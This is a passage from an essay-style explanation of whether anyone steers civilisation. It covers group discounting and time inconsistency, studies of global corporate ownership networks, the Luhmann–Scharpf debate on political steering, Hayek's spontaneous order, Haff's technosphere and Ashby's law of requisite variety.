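To follow a plan, a group also has to keep wanting the same thing. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, the fraction of a benefit's value that remains after each period of waiting. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit one period away is worth 90% of the same benefit now, and a benefit two periods away is worth 81%.

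Two people must choose together between 10 units of benefit at some date and 15 units one period later. The benefit is something like a park, which both can enjoy in full. One person has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other has 0.3. When the earlier date arrives, the patient person values the 15 units at 13.5 and would rather wait, while the impatient person values them at 4.5 and would rather have the 10. Neither person's preference ever changes, because moving both options further into the future reduces their values to that person in the same proportion. But if the two decide by adding their values together, the group's preference changes as the earlier date approaches.

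| Periods until the earlier date | Summed value of 10 units | Summed value of 15 units a period later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.93 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 12.00 | 13.50 |
| 0 | 20.00 | 18.00 |

When the choice is five periods away, the impatient person hardly cares about either option, so almost all of the total comes from the patient person. When the choice arrives, the impatient person cares a great deal. The group therefore plans to wait, then abandons the plan at the last moment. This looks like weakness of will, even though neither member is weak-willed.

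Methods other than adding values also have this problem. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that if people differ in patience, no method that puts the group's plans on a single scale of value can at once respect unanimous preferences, give weight to people of differing patience and be consistent over time. The proof starts from an older result by Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent planner must use one fixed discount factor. If nobody in the group has that discount factor, the planner will sometimes reject something that everyone wants. If someone does have it, the planner has to ignore everyone whose patience is different.

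A simplified version of their example shows how the planner goes wrong. The table gives the value that people with different discount factors place on three plans, each with benefits in three successive periods.

| Discount factor | Plan A: 10, 10, 10 | Plan B: 11, 4, 16 | Plan C: 12, 4, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cares only about the present) | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 (does not discount at all) | 30 | 31 | 29 |

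Suppose the group consists of the first and third people, and a planner tries to be fair by using a discount factor of 0.5. Both people prefer plan B to plan A, one because it starts better and the other because it provides more in total. But the planner prefers A, because B takes too much from the middle period.

Now add the person with the factor of 0.5 to the group as a third member, and let the three vote. B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C. This is Condorcet's cycle again, even though the members differ only in patience. The person with the middle level of patience does not decide the outcome, as the median voter does in Black's result.

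Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose for others who discounted future benefits at different rates. Three quarters of these planners favoured earlier benefits more strongly when the choice was immediate, and fewer than 2% were consistent by the experiment's standard.

### Keeping to a plan

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, accept the mathematics but deny that groups must break their plans. They argue that the theorem's definition of consistency also requires the group to judge every date by the same rule, always treating the present as the starting point. A group that drops this requirement can take account of everyone and still keep to its plans. They also point out that the planners in Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment made only one-off choices. Testing consistency would require asking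 them again later to see whether they would reverse a decision.

To remain consistent, the group must keep judging from the date when it began, which means changing how much each person counts. After each period, the group multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. If the two people with factors of 0.9 and 0.3 start with equal weights, after five periods the patient one counts 243 times as much as the other. So when the choice between 10 and 15 units arrives, the group waits, as it had planned.

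Millner and Heal's example of twins makes this seem less unfair to the impatient person. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ada, who is impatient, spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner then applied the original rule again, she would take some of Bertha's savings to split the remaining money equally. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share. A consistent planner leaves the twins' shares alone. Property makes this possible because the money is divided once and the law then protects each share.

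Real households seem to do something similar. In 2014 Abi Adams and colleagues tested models of how couples divide their spending over time. A model with one common discount factor fitted badly, but a model in which the weight given to each partner's preferences shifted over time fitted considerably better.

Property works for the twins because they can split the money. Humanity can't split the climate and let its impatient half use up their share first. For benefits that people have to share, the group would need something like a constitution or a trust to hold later decision-makers to the original plan. The impatient members would count for less every year and have more and more reason to break the agreement. After ten periods, the ratio in the example would be 59,049 to one.

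The passing of generations makes it even harder for the whole to have a clear goal. Millner and Heal describe a country that discovers a huge oil deposit, which will fund public goods for many generations. The citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract, and they disagree about how much to leave for later. Each generation is likely to reopen the argument, taking its own time as the starting point. A plan covering all the generations could be consistent, but the living would have to set aside their own opinions of how much the future matters. Humanity faces the same problem, because the people who make its long-term plans are mostly dead by the time others have to keep to them.

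### When a whole does act like one agent

In some circumstances, many people taken together do behave like one consistent agent. For consumers, the classic condition, which William Gorman worked out in 1953, is that everyone spends an extra pound in the same way, whatever their income. Moving money from one person to another then has no effect on total purchases, so the baker's good fortune could not shift demand towards bread. In reality, rich and poor people spend extra money very differently.

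Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that total demand can be as badly behaved as in Debreu's theorem even if people are nearly alike, with identical preferences and almost the same income. The difficulty disappears only when their incomes are exactly equal too.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, instead asked when the average of different people's utilities would have the same mathematical form as the utility of one person of the same general kind. For goods that people consume separately, this happens only if an extra unit is worth as much to someone who has plenty as to someone who has almost nothing. Hardly any of the models economists use meet that condition.

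Differences between people can even make total demand more orderly. Suppose each person abruptly stops buying a good when it reaches a certain price. If that price is the same for everyone, total demand collapses all at once, but if it varies, demand falls gradually. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that when preferences are spread widely enough, total demand can be stable even if individuals do not choose rationally, as long as they stay within their budgets. We may therefore learn very little about anyone's aims from smooth, predictable demand, and Kirman warns against treating such regularity as a sign that the economy is an agent.

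A planner can also make a whole economy behave like one consumer. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, discusses an economy in which the distribution of income remains the best one by a planner's standards, whatever happens to prices. Total demand then matches the choices of a single consumer with the planner's preferences. It therefore follows a consistent aim, but that aim is the planner's, and someone would have to keep redistributing income as prices change.

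Sometimes no planner is necessary, because people who pursue their own ends all raise some common quantity without meaning to. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory of these "potential games" in 1996. In the simplest kind, a single number, the potential, depends on what everyone is doing. When one player alone changes course, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If the players have a limited number of options and keep improving their own payoffs one at a time, the potential keeps rising, so they eventually reach a point where no one can do better by changing course alone.

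Many interactions have no potential. For example, a customs officer wants to be at the same port as a smuggler, who wants to be at a different one. Whenever one moves, the other gains by moving too, so they can chase each other between two ports and end up where they started. A potential would have to rise with every move, which is impossible because it must return to its original value when they return to their original positions.

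Drivers choosing between roads do have a potential if the delay on each road depends only on how many people use it. But this potential, the quantity they jointly improve, is generally not their total travel time, so they can settle into a pattern that is slower for everyone than another they could have agreed on. The price of anarchy measures how much they lose by dividing their total travel time when each driver chooses separately by the lowest total they could achieve through coordination.

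An arms race can be a potential game too. In this invented example, higher payoffs are better for the country concerned.

| | Country A's payoff | Country B's payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only A arms | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B arms | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each country gains one unit by arming, whatever the other does, and the potential rises by one. The two governments therefore move to the bottom row, as a single agent would if it wanted as many weapons as possible. Neither government has that goal, and both would be better off in the top row.

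## Is any person, group or institution in charge?

Even if humanity has no goal of its own, a small group with a plan could still direct everyone else, as an empire directs its provinces. The inconsistencies of votes and markets would then matter much less. Many people suspect big business or high finance of directing the world in this way. The suspicion is hard to test because companies own parts of other companies through long chains that cross many borders.

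### The 147 companies

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, traced these chains across the world using a commercial database from 2007. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations, roughly meaning companies with at least 10% of the shares of firms in more than one country. They then followed the ownership links down to subsidiaries and up to shareholders, producing a network of about 600,000 companies and people with a million links between them.

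Such data show who owns a company but not who controls it, so the researchers had to estimate control from ownership, and they tried three rules. Suppose one shareholder owns 20% of a company and 80 others own 1% each. If control matches ownership, the large shareholder has 20% of it. If only a majority owner has control, the large shareholder has none. If control depends on the squares of the shareholdings, the large shareholder has 83%, because squaring gives the small holdings much less weight.

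Control also passes up the chain, so a shareholder who controls a holding company is counted as controlling whatever that company controls. The researchers measured total control by the corporations' revenue. The three rules treat the imaginary shareholder very differently but gave similar results for the world.

| Rule | Control from a 20% holding in the example | Shareholders who together hold 80% of all control | Corporations among them in the core | Share of all control held by those core corporations |
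|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control matches ownership | 20% | 763 | 151 | 39.5% |
| Majority owner has full control | 0% | 737 | 147 | 38.4% |
| Squares of shareholdings | 83% | 648 | 122 | 37.3% |

The "core" is a group of 1,318 companies that all own parts of one another, directly or through other companies. Together they hold about three quarters of their own shares. The well-known finding that 147 companies hold nearly 40% of the control was calculated using the majority rule. About three quarters of the 147 were financial firms, and Barclays, a British bank, held the most control. Vitali and colleagues called the top holders in the core an economic "super-entity".

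The 40% is a share of control over transnational corporations, so it leaves out most of what governments do, including taxation, policing and war. It also counts some revenue more than once. If company A controls B and B controls C, C's revenue counts towards the control of both A and B. The figure covers only power that comes from owning shares. Walmart had one of the largest revenues in the world but scored zero because it owned no shares in other transnational corporations.

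### Owning and commanding

Some of the top shareholders only held shares for other people. The Depository Trust Company, thirty-ninth on the list, holds securities for American banks and brokers. Matthew Jackson, one of the economists who proved the theorem about groups with differing patience, told Science News that when people invest through a financial firm, the firm is often still the official owner. Shareholders may also not use their votes. Jackson admitted that he left the voting to Vanguard, a large fund manager, and was unsure how worrying it would be if everybody did the same.

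Fund managers can therefore collect a lot of votes from people who have no interest in using them, but they do not all vote the same way. Research that Vitali and colleagues cite found that Fidelity, whose parent company was third on their list, voted against management on 33% of corporate governance proposals, while eleven other fund managers did so on more than 60% on average. They do not seem to have been following common instructions on those proposals.

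The study did not observe any joint plan either. Vitali and colleagues say that no research has established whether the super-entity ever acted as a bloc. They thought it could well have, because small groups of companies with shares in one another had affected competition in industries such as airlines and steel. But a fund that buys a small part of every large listed company will own parts of banks and rival fund managers, whether or not anyone wants a bloc. The researchers also had no good way to calculate how tight a core would form by chance.

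The events of September 2008 are hard to reconcile with the idea that these companies were running the world together. Barclays tried to buy Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank that was thirty-fourth on the list and close to collapse. The deal required Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trading obligations, and British regulators would not waive the rule that Barclays' shareholders must vote on this first. Lehman went bankrupt before they could vote, and the crisis that followed badly damaged many of the other firms on the list. This does not prove that there was no bloc, since powerful groups can make terrible mistakes, but any bloc that did exist failed to protect its own members.

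### Newer measurements

Glattfelder and Battiston (2019), in *The architecture of power*, tracked how the network changed between 2007 and 2012. This time they included every kind of company in the database and avoided double-counting revenue. Their measure multiplies ownership shares along a chain, so someone who owns half of a company that owns half of another has potential influence over a quarter of the second company's revenue. Each year, a group of 101 to 150 closely connected shareholders could influence about a sixth of the revenue of all the world's firms. The group's share fell from about a fifth to 16% in 2008 and then stayed fairly stable. Seventy shareholders were in the group every year.

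Glattfelder and Battiston conclude that these power structures are remarkably robust. They defined the top group as the most influential 5% of the core, so one was bound to exist. The more informative findings are how much the group could influence and how many members it kept. A group can also keep largely the same members while they compete with each other, as the richest football clubs do.

Japanese researchers have instead calculated how likely each shareholder is to have the deciding vote. Suppose that Anna owns 10% of a company, while Carl and a holding company own 45% each. Any two of them make a majority, so all three are equally likely to be decisive. Suppose also that Anna and Ben each own half of the holding company. Half the time, Anna decides how the holding company votes, and its 45% plus her own 10% gives her a majority. The other half of the time, Ben decides, and Anna still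 has a one-in-three chance of being decisive. Overall, she has a two-thirds chance of controlling the company, while Carl has only a one-sixth chance despite owning 45%.

Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, applied this method to 2016 data on 49 million companies. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, ranked first when they counted only the shares it held directly, but 31,340th when they looked for the ultimate owners, because BlackRock has shareholders of its own. Under Vitali and colleagues' majority rule, it ranked 882nd on the same data. The ultimate owner with the most power was the government of China, followed by Norway's.

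The newest global measurement, Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki's *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (2023), uses data from December 2020 and attributes control to intermediaries as well as ultimate owners. China's government was again first, with power over companies that had almost $17 trillion in revenue. Excluding Chinese state-owned bodies, BlackRock and Vanguard came next, with nearly $8 trillion each. The method assumes that whoever controls a company always commands its votes. Mizuno and colleagues stress that having this power does not mean using it.

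The studies all find that potential control over companies is very concentrated, but they differ on who has it, and the leading candidates are unlikely to act together. In *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI*, Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues (2026) examined who controls two Italian companies, the bank UniCredit and the energy firm Enel. They suggest that the growing overlap between state and private investment comes less from deliberate coordination than from investors following similar financial logic. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the lack of evidence for a plan.

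Concentrated share ownership still matters, and it seems to be growing. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* (2026) reports that institutional investors' holdings in listed companies have become increasingly concentrated. Large shareholders can push companies on particular questions, as when BlackRock pressed ExxonMobil to assess the risks it faced from climate policies. However, some fund managers now let clients vote on the shares held for them, which may weaken the managers' influence, according to the OECD's *Institutional investor engagement and stewardship*. In Renate Mayntz's terms, the big shareholders have instruments and a target, but nobody has found a common goal or a way for them to agree on one.

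### Power to destroy and power to block

A few people have power over everyone. The president of the United States has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and a large nuclear war could end civilisation as we know it. But steering civilisation takes much more cooperation than destroying it, because millions of people must keep responding for years, while a launch only needs a short chain of people to obey once. In 1991 the Soviet leadership had the largest nuclear arsenal in the world but could not stop the country from breaking up.

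Leaders can use the threat of nuclear war to influence others, and it may well have deterred some invasions. But the threat works only for the most serious matters, because nobody would believe it in a dispute over ordinary policy such as interest rates.

A veto is also a limited power. Suppose that each of the three countries choosing between sea walls, vaccines and a telescope could veto any project. Each could block the others' choices but could not guarantee its own, and the money might never be spent. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, but it could not stop 141 countries from condemning the invasion in the General Assembly a few days later.

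Still, a country can sometimes use a veto to steer. If the others badly want an agreement, it can demand changes to the text in return for its consent. A country that likes things as they are may need only a veto, so it is easier to steer towards the status quo than towards anything new.

Many less famous groups can block things too. Mayntz found that attempts to reform German health care met political resistance from organised groups. Enough groups like these could make a society very hard to steer, even if none of them were in charge. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that even a government with no organised opponents could not direct a modern society.

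### Luhmann's society without a centre

Luhmann held that modern society has no centre or top. The *Translators' Introduction* to an English collection of his essays explains that he distinguished several ways societies are divided. Some consist of similar units, such as villages or clans. Others consist of ranks, with an aristocracy at the top. Modern society consists mainly of systems that do different jobs, such as politics, law, science and the economy. Luhmann called this functional differentiation.

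Each system works by its own criterion, which Luhmann described as a pair of opposites. For courts it is legal or illegal, for science true or false, and for the economy paying or not paying. For politics it is having power or not having it, which in a democracy means being in government or in opposition. Payment is a good reason to hand over a loaf of bread, but people regard bribing a judge as corruption because payment is not supposed to settle whether something is legal.

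On this view, politics is one system among several, although governments may be larger and more powerful than ever. Luhmann believed European thinkers had wrongly assumed that order needs a centre. He saw an advantage in having no centre, because a society divided into separate systems can sometimes keep a crisis in one from spreading to the others. If he was right, David Christian's worry that civilisation will break down because its parts lack a common aim may be misplaced. But Luhmann also knew that the systems depend heavily on one another, and the 2008 financial crisis spread quickly from banks to public budgets and elections.

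Luhmann thought that politics could disturb the other systems, or "irritate" them, as he put it, but that each system responds in its own way. A parliament can pay for cancer research or forbid an experiment, but it cannot make a drug work by voting for it. He believed something similar about the economy.

### A government tries to create jobs

Suppose unemployment is rising, and a government decides to borrow money to build new roads, as the economist John Maynard Keynes might have recommended. Ministers consider whether the plan will win them support, and parliament approves it. So far, everything has happened within politics.

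Companies then receive orders for roads, and each works out how to profit from them. A builder with idle staff and machines may hire people, while a busy one may raise its prices instead. A third may buy a machine that does the work of ten people. Trade unions may ask for higher wages because they now expect the government to prevent unemployment, and investors may react to the announcement before any building starts. The government wanted jobs, but it gets a mixture of jobs, machines and inflation. The next unemployment figures become a new political problem, and the government has to make another announcement.

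According to Römhildt's *(Ent-)Politisierung als Erklärungsmuster* (2014), Luhmann defined steering as reducing a difference, in this case the one between actual unemployment and the level the government wants. He accepted that attempts to steer have effects, though often larger or smaller than intended, and that governments can reduce a few specific differences. But he argued that they cannot steer the economy as a system, because too many causes are at work at the same time and people change their behaviour when they see a government trying to steer them. He compared economic policy to the rain dance of the Hopi, a Native American people.

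### Scharpf and Mayntz reply

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, debated the matter with Luhmann at a congress in Darmstadt in 1988. Scharpf objected mainly that Luhmann understood steering too narrowly, as detailed control from above. He also argued that systems contain organisations, which can handle several kinds of criteria at once. A car company employs lawyers, engineers, accountants and lobbyists, so it can understand a ministry's demands and bargain over them. Each side can often predict what the other will do. Scharpf agreed that no single actor can steer a modern society, but he thought that groups of organisations sometimes can, if each has some of the necessary resources and they take account of one another.

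A dispute in the 1990s over the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, shows what he had in mind. Shell planned to sink it in the Atlantic, and motorists in several countries stopped buying its petrol. By Luhmann's account, the economy could register this only as a loss of sales. But Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) point out in *Politische Steuerung* that, because of the environmental campaign that went with the boycott, Shell knew what would end it and dropped the plan. They also cite research in which government subsidies had considerably more effect on companies' decisions when officials combined them with persuasion.

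Their larger argument is about why governments lost control of their economies. For some decades after the Second World War, most Western industrial countries used Keynesian policies to smooth out booms and slumps, more successfully than Luhmann's theory would predict. They could do this partly because they had agreed on international rules that kept exchange rates fixed but adjustable, lowered tariffs slowly, and let governments restrict the movement of money across their borders.

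These capital controls were especially important. Suppose an investor can earn 5% a year at home, and the government taxes the earnings at 40%, leaving 3%. An investor who cannot take the money abroad will probably accept this. If the controls disappear and investments abroad pay 4% after tax, the government has to cut its tax rate to 20% or risk losing the investment. It then has less money for welfare and creating jobs.

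By the 1970s Keynesian policy was in trouble. Unions had won very large wage increases, governments had taken on more spending and debt, and oil prices had jumped. Some countries still combined full employment with fairly stable prices, while others had mass unemployment and rapid inflation. Economists who thought government intervention was harmful in principle then gained influence in finance ministries and central banks. Governments, first in the English-speaking countries, removed capital controls, privatised industries and opened their markets. Mayntz and Scharpf conclude that politics has lost much of its control over the economy, as Luhmann would have predicted, but mainly because of political decisions rather than the economy's nature.

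Some historical evidence supports them. International trade and investment peaked just before the First World War, and after the crash of the early 1930s governments cut their economies off from one another with tariffs and currency controls. Foreign trade and investment did not regain their pre-war importance until the end of the 1980s. This reversal should not have happened if economies slipped out of political control simply because modern systems grow ever more independent and international.

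But the argument has a weakness, which Mayntz and Scharpf partly concede. Governments wanted open borders, but they may not have foreseen the consequences. If they gave up much of their control without meaning to, this closely resembles Luhmann's picture of politics setting off changes that it cannot direct. Scharpf (2004), in *Politische Steuerung*, compares national governments to boats in a regatta, with unreliable compasses and changing winds. They cannot be sure when, or whether, they will arrive, but he thinks it would be a mistake to confuse them with a raft drifting on the open sea.

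### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test whether the largest shareholders act together by studying how they vote, and whether companies with the same owners change course at the same time for no other obvious reason. Evidence can only partly settle which shareholder has the most control, because the answer also depends on how we define control, as BlackRock's three rankings show.

Mayntz and Scharpf's explanation of why governments lost control over their economies can be tested. It implies that countries with capital controls should be better able to tax and to manage employment than similar countries without them. If they are not, the explanation would be doubtful.

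Other parts of the debate are about definitions. According to Römhildt, Luhmann argued that steering means reducing differences, so a society built on maintaining differences cannot be steered. Even a successful job programme could not refute this argument. Mayntz and Scharpf say that the record of successes and failures could support either side. Luhmann could treat the successes as chance variation, while they preferred to look for the conditions that made success more likely.

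Evidence could help decide between these views. If Scharpf and Mayntz are right, someone who knows a country's institutions and main organisations should be able to predict better than chance which of its policies will work. If nobody can, Luhmann's pessimism would look much more reasonable.

The two sides come closest to agreeing about the world as a whole. Mayntz and Scharpf think international institutions lack the powers and sanctions to make up for what national governments have lost, and could not carry out even a single global policy for economic growth. The European Union can make laws that bind companies directly, but its power is also limited when its members want opposite things.

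## What sets the direction if no one chooses it?

Civilisation has changed in fairly consistent ways over the past two hundred years, although no ruler or committee planned it. People have moved to cities, machines have taken over heavy work, and energy use has kept rising. Whether people can change this direction depends on what causes it. They can change a direction that comes from bad laws by changing the laws, but they probably can't change one that comes from physics.

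### Grown order

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, thought people were too quick to see an organiser behind anything orderly. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973) he distinguished made order, which someone arranges for a purpose, from grown or spontaneous order, which results from many people's actions without anyone intending it. A factory is a made order, while languages, money and markets are mostly grown. Elsewhere he gave the example of a footpath through rough country. The first few walkers each look for an easy way through. Later walkers find it a little easier to follow in their tracks, and eventually a clear path forms without anyone having planned it.

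His best-known paper, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is about how an economy can be orderly when no one knows enough to organise it. One person knows that a ship is about to leave half empty, and another knows that a machine is idle. Much of this knowledge would be out of date before a planning office could collect it.

Prices let people adjust to changes they don't know about. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, perhaps because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and firms that use tin look for ways to use less, without needing to know what happened. Those that can easily switch to another material do so, which leaves more tin for those that can't. Demand for the substitutes then rises, and their makers adjust too. A planner who cut everyone's tin by a tenth would hurt some users badly and others hardly at all. China's fixed grain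 quotas had a related fault.

For prices to work like this, people need to share some rules, such as respecting property and keeping contracts, but Hayek thought they did not need a common purpose. A paper merchant can supply both a church and a society of atheists, and none of the three has to approve of the others' aims. A small band of hunters can agree on a plan for the day because they know one another and can all see the same herd. Millions of strangers can't reach agreement that way, and Hayek argued that a government that gave them a single ranking of aims would have to force it on everyone who disagreed.

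Hayek did believe people could improve the rules. He compared this to growing a crystal. A chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms but cannot place each atom. Similarly, a legislature can influence what kind of society develops but cannot decide who will do what in it.

### Harms that nobody pays for

Prices reflect only the costs that someone has to pay. Suppose a power company can generate a unit of electricity from coal for £40 or from gas for £50. The coal smoke does £30 of damage to people living nearby, and the gas does £5. Including the damage, coal costs £70 and gas £55, but the company pays only for generation, so it burns coal. Customers looking for the cheapest electricity then push it further towards coal.

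Hayek recognised this problem in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he mentioned deforestation and factory smoke as cases where prices do not work and society needs some other kind of regulation. A tax equal to the damage would add the damage to the price. But officials would first have to estimate the damage without a market price, because nobody buys or sells the smoke. The people harmed by carbon dioxide include many who are not yet alive.

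Market forces can harm animals, which cannot bid in a market for better conditions. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of factory farming. Many people separately want to eat meat, and market forces have turned those wishes into a farming system that many people find repugnant.

Another reason Hayek trusted rules that had evolved was that he thought groups with useful customs had tended to prosper and others had copied them. That may be a good reason to respect old customs about property and promises, which many societies have tried in different versions. It is a much weaker reason to trust our current rules for the atmosphere, because we all share one atmosphere and have no more successful example to copy.

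### Haff's technosphere

In Hayek's account, people use the grown order for their own ends, but the American geologist Peter Haff thinks it is at least as true that the order uses people. *Technosphere* (Haff, 2023) defines the technosphere as the network of the world's humans and technological artefacts. It includes farm soils, computers, armies, artworks and most living people, and Haff regards it as a physical system comparable to the atmosphere or the oceans. In a published conversation with the theorist Erich Hörl, Haff accepted that people control technology locally, but said that on the large scale each of us is "like a molecule in a wave".

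Haff borrowed his method from statistical physics. The historian of science Jürgen Renn explains in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere* that this means describing only collective behaviour, as one might describe traffic by the density of cars on a road and ignore the individual cars. Haff (2014) arrived at six rules in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*.

- Inaccessibility: large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts. A bank cannot move a clerk's hand, so it needs a manager or a screen to pass on the instruction.
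- Impotence: most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
- Control: a person cannot control a technological system that has more possible behaviours than the person has.
- Reciprocity: people can interact directly only with systems of about their own size, such as a car, and not with a microchip or the whole technosphere.
- Performance: most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running.
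- Provision: the technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and do that work.

The rule of impotence has exceptions. In *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* (2021), the philosopher João Ribeiro Mendes points out that a few saboteurs can black out part of a country's power grid, although this damages the system without steering it. He also quotes Haff's bleakest illustration of the rule of performance, that the sick and the homeless are "broken parts" from the technosphere's point of view. Few people could choose to leave the technosphere. Haff has estimated that without it, the human population would fall to about ten million.

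The last two rules together help explain why the technosphere grows. People work to get the things they want from it, and their work extends it, so it can supply more. Haff adds that when energy is abundant, a system like this has more ways to increase its energy use than to keep it constant. He therefore expects consumption to keep rising, which he thinks puts humanity in a dilemma. People need more and more energy to improve their lives and prepare for disasters, but no system can increase its energy use forever, and the side effects may eventually come faster than people can respond.

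Haff's claim can at least be tested. Britain is richer than it was in 2000 but uses less energy, which suggests that growth does not always require more energy. However, Britain uses less partly because it imports goods that other countries use energy to make, and Haff's claim is about the whole world, where energy consumption has kept rising.

### Does everything want to survive?

Haff later added a rule of agency, under which every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. He does not mean that the technosphere is conscious or has intentions, but the claim is still a large one, and it is less informative than it sounds.

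Haff (2018), in *3.3 Regulative and constitutive rules*, explains that his general rules follow from what it means to be an organised system that lasts. They describe what the parts of any such system must do, but not why they do it. We can apply this to a candle flame, which keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing it up the wick. Its parts must support its survival, or there would be no flame. But nothing in the flame responds to protect it when someone is about to blow it out.

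The same may be true of the technosphere. Its persistence does not by itself show that it has a purpose, any more than the long rise in energy use does. Haff himself says that most questions about a specific system require studying how that system works. For example, investors who have paid for oil wells and pipelines will try to get their money back, which slows the move to renewable energy. We can explain this resistance without supposing that the technosphere has a purpose.

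### Ashby's law

Haff's rule of control has a more solid basis in the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out in the 1950s. Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. "Variety" here means the number of different things that can happen.

Suppose the weather can leave a room zero to five degrees colder than its owner wants, in whole degrees. The heater is either off or on, and adds three degrees when on.

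| Weather cools the room by | Best setting | Final temperature below target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | 0 |
| 1 | Off | 1 |
| 2 | Off | 2 |
| 3 | On | 0 |
| 4 | On | 1 |
| 5 | On | 2 |

The heater has only two settings to counter six disturbances, so it can at best reduce six possible temperatures to three. It would need six settings to reach the target every time.

The same reasoning works for larger numbers. If a controller faces 1,000 disturbances and has only 10 responses, it must use the same response for at least 100 of them. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, at least 100 outcomes remain possible, however well the controller chooses. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected this with Claude Shannon's theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.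 A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The disturbances amount to almost 10 bits, and the responses can cancel about 3.3 of these, leaving about 6.6.

Nobody can determine everything the technosphere does, because it can do vastly more things than any person can. But control can also mean keeping certain variables within acceptable limits, as a body does with its temperature, and Ashby was interested in this kind of control. If the owner of the room is comfortable up to two degrees below the target, two settings are enough. Similarly, a controller with 10 responses can handle 1,000 disturbances if the 100 remaining outcomes are all acceptable. A civilisation might leave almost everything alone and try to keep only a few quantities within limits, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

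The condition about different outcomes also matters, because a controller can manage with fewer responses when one measure blocks many disturbances. A roof, for example, protects against rain, hail and falling leaves, so nobody has to choose a separate response to each.

Haff's rule is also about a single human, and organisations can do much more. If three officials have 10 responses each and their choices combine, they have 1,000 between them. An office of a hundred people has more combinations than anyone could list. But most combinations will be useless unless the officials work together, and rules that keep them working together reduce what each may do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in a delivery company. Drivers with complete freedom could deal with more surprises on the road, but might use that freedom against the company's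 aims. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do, and point out that responses must come in time. For example, a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year won't keep a room warm, however powerful the heater.

Haff responded to the point about organisations by writing, according to Mendes, that the technosphere is not like a giant navy ship. People can control a complex system if its designers matched its operation to what its operators can do, but nobody designed the technosphere. This is a fair description of how the technosphere arose, but it does not settle what people can do now. Engineers use dams to control the flow of many rivers, even though nobody designed the rivers.

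### Haff's critics

In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017), Donges, Lucht and colleagues call Haff's view of human agency extreme. They agree that existing technology strongly limits what people can do, but see at best mixed evidence that technology develops independently of human intentions. Their counterexamples include the worldwide ban on CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer, and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power.

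These examples are not quite decisive. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with other chemicals, and Germans kept using electricity after their reactors closed, so Haff could say that only some parts of the technosphere changed and the whole carried on as before. But people deliberately chose a technosphere that does not destroy the ozone layer, and life would be very different in one that does. If Haff's theory treats that choice as a minor detail, it leaves out much of what people want to know when they ask who sets the direction.

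Donges and colleagues also object that Haff's view is incompatible with the thinking behind sustainable development, including the United Nations' goals. Haff replied in 2023 that physical necessity determines which goals are achievable. He is right on this point, since a theory can be true even if it is discouraging. But he did not discuss the counterexamples in that reply, which are the stronger objection.

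Haff also seems to allow for more choice than his theory does. He suggests that people might support rising energy use in return for directing more of the energy to medicine or to removing carbon from the air. Anyone who could carry out such a bargain would be steering the technosphere, yet he tells us in the same chapter to give up the idea of controlling it.

The critics propose putting back a level of agency that Haff tends to skip. Donges and colleagues call it macro-agency, the collective ability of states, bureaucracies and similar bodies to change large technologies. A single voter cannot close a power station, for example, but voters can change the government, which can. Macro-agency comes from the individuals in these bodies and has no will of its own. The critics want researchers to build computer models that include all these levels and show how far decisions at each one affect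 the whole. These models would have to account for the way people may change their behaviour after reading theories about society.

Some of the best evidence for Haff comes from the same paper. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, calculates population, capital, agriculture, resources and pollution from one another, with no planner making choices. Donges and colleagues say that it has simulated the world's development since the early 1970s remarkably well. If people's large decisions had often changed the general trend, the model should have done worse. But a model can get a few global totals right while missing differences that people care about very much. World3 does not model which countries are democracies or whether there is a nuclear war.

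Renn agrees with Haff that the technosphere organises itself and that most people can do little to influence it. But he points out that its structures can change gradually or even break down, so its future is not fixed. He prefers the word "ergosphere", from the Greek for work, because it draws attention to what human labour can transform. He also warns against attributing agency to a larger power such as Nature or Fate and then relying on it. Haff hardly expects the technosphere to look after us, but someone who believed it ran itself might well stop trying to change it.

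### A swimmer in the rapids

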